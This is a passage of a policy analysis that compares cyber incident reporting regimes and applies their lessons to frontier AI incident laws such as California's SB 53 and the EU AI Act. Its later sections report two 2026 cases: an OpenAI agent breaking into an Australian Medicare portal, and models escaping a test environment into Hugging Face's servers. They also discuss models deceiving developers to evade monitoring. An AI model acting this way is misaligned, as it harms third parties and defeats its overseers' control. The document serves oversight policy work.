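| The US and the EU also accept each other's reports | 4 |

No reform under discussion would cut the number of reports to four, because CIRCIA's agreements cover only US federal agencies and the Digital Omnibus covers only EU law. Six is more realistic, but it depends on CISA reaching agreements with TSA and DC3, and on Germany accepting both kinds of EU report together.

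A company can also lose legal protection by combining reports, because CIRCIA's use restriction does not apply when a regulator accepts the CISA report in place of a separate one. A company with weak defences might therefore prefer to file two reports, a frank one to CISA and a cautious one to its regulator. If Congress wants one frank report instead, it will have to extend the protection to reports that serve both purposes.

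## Do operators comply, and do the reports help?

Nobody can calculate what share of reportable incidents operators report, because nobody knows the total. Authorities see only the reports they receive, so they can't distinguish an operator that hides an attack from one that never notices it.

### Why a rise in reports is hard to interpret

The number of reports depends on how many reportable incidents happen, how many of those the operators detect, and how many of the detected ones they report. In this invented example, three quite different changes each double the total:

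| What changed | Reportable incidents | Share detected | Share of detected incidents reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting year) | 500 | 60% | 50% | 150 |
| Attackers became twice as active | 1,000 | 60% | 50% | 300 |
| Operators reported everything they detected | 500 | 60% | 100% | 300 |
| The law covered twice as many companies | 1,000 | 60% | 50% | 300 |

More attacks would be bad news and better compliance would be good news, but the authority would see 300 reports either way.

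Belgium received 635 incident notifications in 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than in 2024, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026). The centre attributes the increase partly to NIS2, DORA and better detection, but also believes attackers put more pressure on Belgian organisations.

Two details suggest that the new rules contributed a good deal to the increase in reports. Ransomware incidents, which are harder to hide than most attacks, barely changed, at 105 compared with 109 a year earlier. Notifications that did not concern cyber incidents rose from roughly 20 to 79, which a rise in attacks cannot explain. But account compromises, the most common kind of attack in 2025 with 144 cases, may really have increased.

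Switzerland's duty is newer, so its figures show how a regime starts up. The agency had received 164 mandatory reports by late September 2025, and 222 by the end of the year, according to the Swiss NCSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The total had reached 325 when the agency published NCSC's *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026) on 30 March. Inside IT's *Cyber-Meldepflicht beschert dem Bacs Mehrarbeit* (2026) gives 200 for the first half of 2026. Subtracting these totals from one another gives an approximate count for each quarter:

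| Period | Mandatory reports in Switzerland |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 77 |
| July to late September 2025 | 87 |
| Late September to December 2025 | 58 |
| January to late March 2026 | 103 |
| Late March to June 2026 | 97 |

Fines became possible on 1 October 2025. Reports fell over the next three months, then rose sharply in early 2026. The numbers are small, so the fall may be chance, but the threat of a fine did not immediately bring a large increase in reports.

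The monthly average rose by roughly a third, from about 25 reports in 2025 to 33 in 2026. Inside IT notes that the 2026 total could be almost double the 2025 one, but that comparison exaggerates the growth because the duty applied for only nine months of 2025.

After six months, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre was satisfied that operators had met their obligation and reported within 24 hours. It can check whether the reports it received were on time, but it has no similar check on operators that did not report. In August 2026 it said the number of ransomware attacks was probably higher than its count because not all victims report. Some of those victims have no legal duty to report.

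### What goes wrong in EU-wide statistics

ENISA publishes combined totals of the incident figures from member states. Otmar Lendl of Austria's national CSIRT criticised these totals in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (February 2026). The early years appear to contain only telecom reports, which companies filed under a separate law, and reports under NIS1 begin in 2020. Part of the long-term growth therefore comes from including reports filed under additional laws.

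NIS2 should have produced a jump in reports in each country, but it took effect at different times, so the pooled figures spread those jumps over more than two years. Lendl would instead count months from the date NIS2 took effect in each country. This would have helped Austria, which was trying to estimate how many reports to expect when its law took effect later in 2026.

The causes of incidents also changed suddenly. Ali and Hicks cite figures showing that system failures accounted for 51 per cent of reported incidents across the EU in 2024 and malicious actions for 37 per cent. In 2025 malicious actions overtook system failures, and Lendl complains that ENISA did not explain why.

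One possible explanation is a change in who reports. In Austria's NIS1 data, voluntary reports concern malicious activity much more often than mandatory ones. Suppose 30 per cent of mandatory reports and 80 per cent of voluntary ones describe attacks. With 1,000 mandatory and 100 voluntary reports, attacks make up 35 per cent of the total. If voluntary reports then rise to 1,000, that share rises to 55 per cent, even though the proportion of attacks within each group is unchanged.

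Countries also differ in how readily their operators report. A small state with a low reporting threshold could produce more reports than several large ones, and Lendl had heard from a mid-sized state that received fewer reports than Austria. Lendl recommends comparing reports per head of population and investigating any country that stands out.

Lendl concludes that the figures are not fit for decision making as they stand. That seems right for decisions that depend on trends, such as whether to spend more on stopping attacks or on preventing faults. Attacks may well have increased in 2025, but readers cannot tell an increase from a change in reporting by looking at the published totals. ENISA could fix much of this problem by publishing more detailed breakdowns.

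### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a later catch is marked. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the total number of incidents from two lists of them.

Suppose operators report 60 incidents in a year, and an intelligence agency learns of 90 from its own sources. Twenty incidents are on both lists. Operators therefore reported 20 of the 90 incidents that the agency knew about, or 22 per cent. If they were just as likely to report the incidents that the agency missed, their 60 reports would also be 22 per cent of the true total:

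60 × 90 / 20 = 270

The two lists contain 130 different incidents between them, so another 140 would be on neither.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. This is often false. An attack that shuts a hospital will probably reach both lists, while a spy who copies files quietly may reach neither. The next example separates the two kinds of incident:

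| | Actual incidents | Reported | Known to the agency | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible attacks | 100 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Silent intrusions | 300 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 90 | 31 |

An analyst who saw only the bottom row would estimate 174 incidents (60 × 90 / 31) and conclude that operators had reported 34 per cent of them, when they had actually reported 15 per cent of 400. The method underestimates the total, and so overstates compliance, when incidents on one list are more likely to be on the other.

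The estimated reporting rate can also be too low, because some victims who have called the agency for help may think they need not file a formal report. If 10 of the 20 operators in the original example had thought so, there would be 50 reports and only 10 matches. The estimate would rise to 450 incidents with 11 per cent reported, although operators had reported 50 out of 270, or 19 per cent.

Both lists must also cover the same kinds of organisation and incident over the same period, and analysts need enough detail to match the entries. Even then, an estimate based on 20 matches could be about 80 incidents too high or too low by chance alone.

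The FBI obtained a list of victims from the Hive ransomware gang. This list was more independent of police reports than most would be, because whether the gang recorded an attack did not depend on whether the victim called the police.

### How much do the UK's reports capture?

Ali and Hicks, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, compared reports under the UK's NIS Regulations with the number of serious incidents handled by the NCSC, which funded the research. Freedom of information law does not apply to GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, so the researchers asked the sector regulators instead. They made 22 requests in September 2025 and received the last answers by 20 November.

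The regulators gave these figures for 2024:

| Sector and area | All NIS reports | Cybersecurity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 |
| All sectors, Northern Ireland | 33 | 8 |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 |
| Drinking water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 |
| Health, England | 6 | 5 |
| Digital service providers, UK | 5 | 2 |
| Digital infrastructure, UK | 4 | 2 |
| Civil aviation, UK | 1 | 0 |
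| Energy, Great Britain | 0 | 0 |
| Drinking water, Scotland | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 103 | 30 |

Only 29 per cent of the reports concerned cybersecurity. The rest covered other failures, such as a power cut at an English health organisation. Regulators also received 59 reports that fell below the legal threshold, 48 of them about health in England, so some operators report more than they must.

Scotland's health service and Northern Ireland supplied 65 per cent of the reports, although only about a tenth of the UK's population lives in those two places. Attackers are unlikely to target them that much more than the rest of the UK. Ali and Hicks found that regulators appear to apply different thresholds. For example, one Scottish report concerned an infected plugin on a corporate website, while England's health threshold depends on harm or risk to patients.

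The 30 cybersecurity reports describe at most 26 separate incidents, because five Scottish health boards reported the same breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik. Some of the reports were voluntary, including three of the four on digital infrastructure.

The NCSC classed 89 of the incidents it handled between September 2023 and August 2024 as significant or highly significant. Ali and Hicks infer that the NIS Regulations may miss around two-thirds of such incidents. They expect the real gap to be larger, since the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents the following year.

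But the two lists measure different things and overlap for only eight months. The NCSC also helps government bodies and large companies that the regulations do not cover, and it can rate an espionage case as significant even if no service stopped. Ali and Hicks acknowledge that the NCSC covers more organisations, classifies incidents differently and has other sources of information.

The researchers also could not find out how many incidents were on both lists, which they would need to estimate the total by capture-recapture. Even if the lists were otherwise comparable, the estimate would be about 231 incidents if 10 matched and about 116 if 20 matched. The NCSC could do this calculation because it keeps its own list and also receives the regulators' reports.

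The comparison is therefore good evidence that the UK's rules bring in few reports of cyberattacks. It is weak evidence that operators are breaking those rules, because an operator that did not report an intruder spying on its network may have complied fully with the continuity test.

Evidence on lateness is also limited. In an earlier freedom of information response, the Scottish Government said 11 of 20 NIS reports had arrived more than 72 hours after the incident occurred. The legal deadline runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident, so some of the 11 may have been on time.

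### Australia's ransom payments and government bodies

Australian organisations reported 94 ransom payments in the first eight months of the new reporting duty, to January 2026. Critical infrastructure operators made 19 of these reports and larger businesses outside critical infrastructure made 75, between 7 and 13 every month, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026).

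Nobody knows how many payments went unreported. The Department of Home Affairs expects the number of reported payments to grow as companies get used to the duty, so an increase next year would not by itself show that more victims are paying. The department moved from education towards enforcement in January, but the maximum fine of A$19,800 is small compared with many ransoms.

The figures also don't show how often victims pay, because they don't include a count of refusals. The 94 payments would mean that nearly half of victims paid if there were 200 attacks, but only a tenth if there were 940.

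Australia can better estimate the share of incidents that its own government bodies report, because the Australian Signals Directorate surveys them on the incidents they observe. In 2024–25, only 35 per cent of these bodies told the Directorate about at least half of the incidents they observed, up from 32 per cent a year earlier, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*.

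The 65 per cent that reported fewer than half of their incidents may still have complied, because government policy requires these bodies to report only significant incidents and those they must report elsewhere. A department that observed 100 incidents, 90 of them trivial, could report the other 10 and comply fully. The survey would be much more useful if it measured the share of *significant* incidents each body had reported.

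The firmest evidence about compliance comes from investigations of individual cases. GAO found that about half of US defence contractors' mandatory reports were late, and South Korean investigators found that KT had known about malware it never reported. Each finding covers one industry in one country, but neither depends on estimating the total number of incidents.

### Have reports led to warnings or help?

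The best evidence that mandatory reports help would be a traceable case in which an operator filed one, the authority warned others, and one of them found or stopped the same attacker. The Swiss, Belgian and US agencies describe plenty of useful work, but in their published accounts they do not link it to particular mandatory reports.

The Swiss NCSC says that reports let it recognise patterns of attack early and warn other operators in time, but it gives no example. Its annual report describes how it found a network of more than 2,000 hijacked devices that state-sponsored attackers were using as cover, and limited the devices' misuse by sharing what it knew with other countries. The NCSC attributes this to its threat intelligence team, not to mandatory reporting.

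The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium sent 32,005 targeted warnings in 2025, 42 per cent more than the year before, and carried out 103 emergency response operations. At most about one notification in six led to such an operation. CISA's then acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, testified to Congress that the agency helped more than 4,000 victims in 2025 and shared more than 2,500 threat and incident reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

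These figures count activity, and a warning can be accurate and prompt without changing anything. Suppose an agency uses one report to warn 100 utilities. Fifty do not use the affected product, 30 have already heard from its manufacturer, and 15 would have installed the fix that week anyway. The agency can publish a count of 100 warnings, although only five utilities benefited.

When CSIS asked security officers, lawyers and officials whether US reporting rules were working, it found no evidence yet that the rules were producing warnings or more investment in security, but it did find more attention from company boards. Three lawyers said more companies were bringing in experts to run hours-long practice incidents at annual board meetings. One security officer used the SEC's rule to get a larger budget, while auditors and lawyers inundated another with questions. Most of these findings concern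 public disclosure to investors, so they may not apply to confidential reports.

CIRCIA cannot supply better evidence until its rule takes effect.

Switzerland's reporting duty has a more plausible indirect benefit. Operators file reports through an online platform that the agency also uses to send warnings and a weekly threat summary, so the duty gives them a reason to register. By the end of 2025 about 1,600 organisations were on the platform, and the agency says its warnings now reach many more organisations directly. This is useful, but a duty to register would achieve it without requiring anyone to report an attack.

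Reports have also produced new statistics, such as Australia's count of ransom payments. But the public learned most of the early figures only because Secolve, a security company, made a freedom of information request. On the day the reporting duty began, The Strategist's *Mandatory ransomware reporting* had argued that the duty would fall short of its potential unless the government shared what it learned. Anonymous summaries of how attackers got in would help companies more than a count of payments.

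Some authorities may not have that information to share. England's health department knew that five of its six NIS incidents in 2024 were ransomware, but told Ali and Hicks that it held no data on how the attackers got in. Another hospital would need that detail to protect itself. The NCSC may have collected it separately, but the regulator had not received it through the mandatory reports.

No government covered here appears to have published an evaluation of how many attacks its mandatory reports helped prevent, or of how that benefit compares with the cost to operators. The case that these reports help still rests mostly on the economic argument that one victim's information can protect others, and on agencies' descriptions of their own work. These are reasonable grounds for trying mandatory reporting, but they don't support confident claims that it works.

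### Can the authorities read what they receive?

Switzerland's agency can easily handle the mandatory reports it receives. It received 222 in nine months, less than one a day. If each took a full working day, one analyst could read them all in about a year, and the agency had 71 staff. The 64,733 voluntary reports it received in 2025, many about attempted fraud, take much more work.

The agency was still short of money. It spent CHF 18.4 million in 2025, and parliament added CHF 10 million for 2026 and another CHF 5 million from 2027. Its director, Florian Schütz, said the increase would make up for underfunding and pay for new legal tasks, particularly the reporting duty. Besides reading the reports, the agency has to run the platform, follow up incidents and warn others.

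CISA faces a much larger increase in report volume with a smaller workforce than it had two years ago. It lost about a third of its staff during the first year of the Trump administration, according to Smalley (2026) in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. In June 2026 the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the agency was "about half-staffed from what we need to be" and promised to fill about 600 jobs. By September it had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances.

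Gottumukkala said CISA had triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025, or about 82 a day. CISA expects 72 reports a day under CIRCIA, which would nearly double that number if it would not have received any of them otherwise. Reading them would take about 33 analysts, roughly an eighth of the waiting recruits. CISA could therefore probably find enough people to read the reports, but Geller describes the recruits as rebuilding core teams, which already have other work.

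Money and staff can also run short after a system is working. CSIS gives the example of the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of software flaws that companies use to decide what to repair. In 2024 a slowdown at the agency that runs it left thousands of flaws waiting for analysis. Companies kept submitting information, but security teams could not fully use it until someone had processed it. A backlog of incident reports would do more harm, because a warning about an active attacker loses its value within days.

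## What can frontier AI incident reporting take from these regimes?

Since January 2026, companies that develop the most capable AI models have had to report certain incidents to the state of California. New York and Illinois will add their own reporting requirements in January 2027, and the EU already has one. The deadlines in these AI rules are similar to those in cyber rules, but the state laws set a far higher threshold for reporting. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that the threshold matters more than the deadline.

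### What the three state laws require

The state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law, SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
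- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from events such as an autonomous cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

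The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a reportable incident in almost the same words. A developer therefore has to decide only once whether an incident qualifies. US cyber regulators have not achieved this consistency.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
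| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Clock trigger | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

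In an emergency, the developer must contact "an authority" suited to the incident, such as the police, but none of the laws specifies which one. A developer would have a day to work out whom to contact, and confusion about where to report already keeps some victims of cyberattacks from reporting.

New York's 72-hour rule may be less strict than Illinois's. Suppose a developer's engineers reasonably believe on Monday 1 March that an incident has occurred, and managers formally determine this on Monday 8 March. In Illinois, the developer would have to report by Thursday 4 March. New York's text allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from reasonable belief, without specifying that the earlier one applies, so the developer could argue that it has until Thursday 11 March. The legislature probably meant the earlier one.

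New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The reporting section of the Illinois law gives no later date, so the reporting duty appears to start in January 2027.

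California and New York require all frontier developers to report, but can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a limit that California's lacks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

### The EU's tiered deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

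A voluntary Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into numbers. Providers can comply with the act in other ways. The duties began in August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets these deadlines for a first report:

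| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline after the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

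The deadlines also apply when the provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was responsible. This is useful because proving that a model's advice caused an accident may take weeks. The provider must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

If criminals used an AI model to help shut down a power grid, the grid operator would have to send its NIS2 early warning within 24 hours, and the model's provider would have two days to report. The provider's report could include details the operator cannot see, such as what the criminals asked the model to do.

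Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a separate duty under Article 73 of the act to report incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) distinguished this duty from the one for general-purpose models. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 depends on the act's classification of high-risk systems, so reporting under it will in practice start later too. The postponement does not affect providers of general-purpose models.

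### How closely do they follow cyber rules?

The clearest similarity to CIRCIA is in Illinois, where a developer has 72 hours to report after learning facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. CIRCIA sets the same deadline in nearly the same words. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws, as CIRCIA does.

The states also provide for a form of mutual recognition. If a federal rule is at least as strict as theirs, California and New York may let developers comply with it instead, and Illinois must do so if the rule also requires independent audits. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of the report at the same time. Because they would send it themselves, the agencies would not have to negotiate a transfer, as CISA must with other agencies. No federal duty exists yet, so a developer with one critical safety incident could owe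 reports to five offices: one each in California and New York, two in Illinois, and the AI Office in Brussels.

The state AI laws lack other useful features of cyber rules. The state forms cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. They do not cover how the model got past its controls, which another developer would need to know. Developers "may" correct or add to a report, whereas CIRCIA would require updates. None of the state laws requires developers to preserve evidence of an incident, or stops the state from using a report to penalise the developer that sent it.

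The European code is closer to the better cyber regimes. It requires a root cause analysis and five years of record-keeping, because evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a provider notices an incident. Under the code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this principle with data breach notices under the GDPR, and adds that nobody yet knows whether it will hold in practice.

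These similarities do not show that lawmakers used cyber rules as their model. California's legislative findings give reasons for prompt reporting but cite no cyber law. The bill came after the governor vetoed an earlier one, SB 1047, and then asked a working group for a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the Commission said it wanted to align reporting with a framework written for AI incidents by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

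### The Medicare portal: 83 days before anyone told the victim

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government released to parliament:

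| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get restricted data from one health agency, then breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
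| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent obtained files that were not public. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he also complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that three other government systems were potentially affected.

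OpenAI knew about the breach of the Services Australia portal at least 29 days before the agency did. Cyber reporting rules work badly in this situation because they require the breached organisation to report. Australia's 12-hour and 72-hour deadlines start when the operator of a critical asset becomes aware of an incident. Even if the portal counted as a critical asset, which seems unlikely, Services Australia could not have reported a breach it had not noticed. Nothing in those rules clearly required OpenAI to report it.

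California's law applied to OpenAI, but the breach almost certainly fell below its threshold. The breach caused no known death or injury, and its damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category would require evidence that the agent had misled OpenAI itself.

If the breach had qualified and the reporting period had begun on 12 August, California's deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. A 72-hour deadline would have been 15 August, 26 days before the email. But a report filed that day would still have come 57 days after the breach, because OpenAI took so long to find it.

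The government's own delay was shorter but easier to avoid. OpenAI wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability", so staff first checked whether the flaw was real, as is normal for a vulnerability disclosure. Had OpenAI reported an intrusion to the Australian Signals Directorate, which already takes urgent calls from infrastructure operators, senior officials would probably have heard sooner. Governments writing AI rules could easily copy this arrangement by naming one office that accepts reports at any hour and telling foreign developers how to reach it.

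### Hugging Face: a break-in during a test

In July, OpenAI disclosed "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Either Hugging Face, the victim, or OpenAI could have noticed the intrusion first, since Hugging Face had its own server records and OpenAI had records of the test. But only OpenAI was well placed to say that the intruders were its models and what they had been trying to do.

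If CIRCIA had been in force, Hugging Face would have had to report the attack, provided that the company was large enough or met another criterion, such as supplying technology to the federal government. CIRCIA's exclusion for authorised security tests would not have applied, because Hugging Face had not agreed to the test. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the attack, because the servers were not its own.

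According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover this break-in either, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. New York and Illinois copied its definition, so they would not have received a report either, despite their shorter deadlines.

The European code comes closest, with its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident takes priority over the code's, and it requires harm to people, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. A break-in that did little damage might not meet that definition. A provider could also argue that the duty does not cover a model it has not yet put on the EU market, although the code also calls for providers to manage risks during development.

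OpenAI has since asked for stricter rules. In August it urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company asked for national requirements that would include incident reporting, independent assessment and evaluation before release. OpenAI has an interest in national rules, since one set would be easier to follow than several state ones and smaller competitors might find compliance harder to afford. Its support still weakens the objection that developers could not comply with a broader duty.

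Other AI companies disclosed worrying events of their own after the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Voluntary disclosure can therefore reveal such events, but each company chooses what to disclose and when.

### When the reporter caused the harm

The usual argument for cyber incident reporting assumes that the reporting company is a victim, which makes it reasonable to offer help and some legal protection. An AI developer may instead have caused the harm. It then has more to lose from reporting, because the people affected could sue, and the public has less reason to protect it.

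The state fines do little to offset this. Suppose a developer expects disclosure to cost it $20 million (*D*) in lawsuits and lost business, and the maximum fine (*S*) is $1 million. Reporting then pays only if the chance of discovery is above *D* / (*D* + *S*), or about 95 per cent. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If disclosure would cost it €20 million, reporting would pay once the chance of discovery was above about 6 per cent.

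Some cyber rules cover companies whose products put others at risk, and these are better templates than CIRCIA. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers report exploited flaws in their products, and US banks' suppliers must warn the banks about serious disruptions. An AI law could similarly require a developer to tell the owner of any system that its model has broken into. None of the three state laws does so. The duty would have to protect organisations that have never dealt with the developer as well as its customers, since an agent can break into either.

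Legislators could also narrow the use restriction so that it stops regulators from fining a developer over facts it reports on time, but doesn't stop victims from suing or prosecutors from bringing charges. The developer would still have a reason to report early.

Developers can also be ordinary victims of cyber incidents, and in those cases the analogy with cyber rules is almost exact. Foreign spies who copied the weights of a leading model could use it without its safeguards. Under the state definition, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury, and by then a warning would be of little use. CIRCIA would probably cover the theft as a substantial loss of confidentiality if the developer was a covered entity. The European code gives the developer five days to report it.

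### Can a report be anonymous when there are so few developers?

CIRCIA would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to between five and 15 providers. With so few providers, if an official tells the industry that "a developer" lost control of an agent during a security test, competitors may identify the company within minutes.

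California must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Aggregating two incidents at two companies would conceal very little about either one. With a reporting threshold as high as California's, there may be no incidents to aggregate.

The small number of frontier AI developers also has advantages. CISA would need about 33 analysts to read the reports it expects, while an AI office could assign an official to each developer and call them all in an afternoon. After an incident, the office could also warn the other developers confidentially without describing what happened. For example, if an agent had exploited a common weakness in test environments, the other developers would need to know about the weakness but not whose agent it was.

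Statistics from a dozen companies would have little value, so AI regulators have more to gain from investigating individual incidents thoroughly. Australia's no-fault Cyber Incident Review Board is a better model for this than a reporting form. For serious incidents that are already public, such as the one at Hugging Face, anonymity would serve no purpose.

The number of reporting providers may not stay small. The same experts warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which would be generous for 15 providers but much less so for a hundred.

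### Who checks the developer's monitoring?

A reporting duty does not help with incidents that nobody detects, as SK Telecom's long breach showed. The problem may be worse for AI developers because much of the evidence is in training and testing records that outsiders never see. Services Australia did not find the intrusion in its own systems, and the public learned of it because OpenAI searched its old records and chose to report what it found.

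If companies must report only the incidents they know about, they have a reason not to look for them, as under cyber rules. A developer that searches billions of runs will find incidents to report, and it could avoid reporting them by never searching, since it could then truthfully say it knows of none.

Independent audits could reduce the problem. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies critical safety incidents. But the audit doesn't cover the section of the act that requires incident reporting, so auditors need not check whether the developer reported every incident it found.

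An auditor could also test the monitoring directly. Suppose the auditor plants 50 simulated incidents in a developer's records and the monitoring system flags 30 of them, or 60 per cent. If the same system has found 12 real incidents, the true total is probably closer to 20. Like other capture-recapture estimates, this one could be too low, because simulated incidents may be easier to spot than real ones.

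Employees are another check. California and Illinois protect staff who report serious dangers, but New York's law does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. Members of the public can report incidents in all three states, which would help an organisation that finds an agent in its network before the developer does.

### Should near misses count?

Serious cyberattacks are common, so governments can learn a great deal from the harm they have caused. The AI disasters that most worry legislators have not happened yet, so if developers report only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage, the first report may come too late to help prevent one.

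The US electricity industry has already tried a threshold based on actual harm, and it produced no reports at all in 2015 or 2016.

The state laws partly address this argument in two ways. The deception category requires no harm, although a developer can dispute whether the catastrophic risk "materially increased". Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Cyber regimes have no close equivalent to these summaries, and regulators could learn from AI law here. The European code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, yet it calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

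The main objection to a broader duty is the number of reports it would produce. Suppose a developer reviews 2 billion runs and finds that the model tried to exceed its instructions once per million runs. That would be 2,000 reports, which two or three analysts could read in a year at two hours each. If it happened once per 10,000 runs, there would be 200,000 reports, and the agency would need 250 analysts for a single company. Most of the reports would describe trivial events, such as an agent opening a file it did not need.

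A narrower test could avoid this. Developers could report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, whatever the damage, and summarise lesser events every three months. Both 2026 incidents would have qualified. Engineers can usually tell whether a model entered an outside system much sooner than they can estimate the effect on catastrophic risk. The test would miss some important warnings, such as a model that disabled its monitoring but stayed inside the company's network. The rules would therefore still need the deception category, preferably without its catastrophic-risk condition.

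Regulators would have to define "near miss" themselves rather than leave it to developers. When US utilities could each decide what counted as an attempted attack, they sent only 16 reports in four years.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have to take up the reporting threshold on its own initiative. Its decision could matter outside California. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the state's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.
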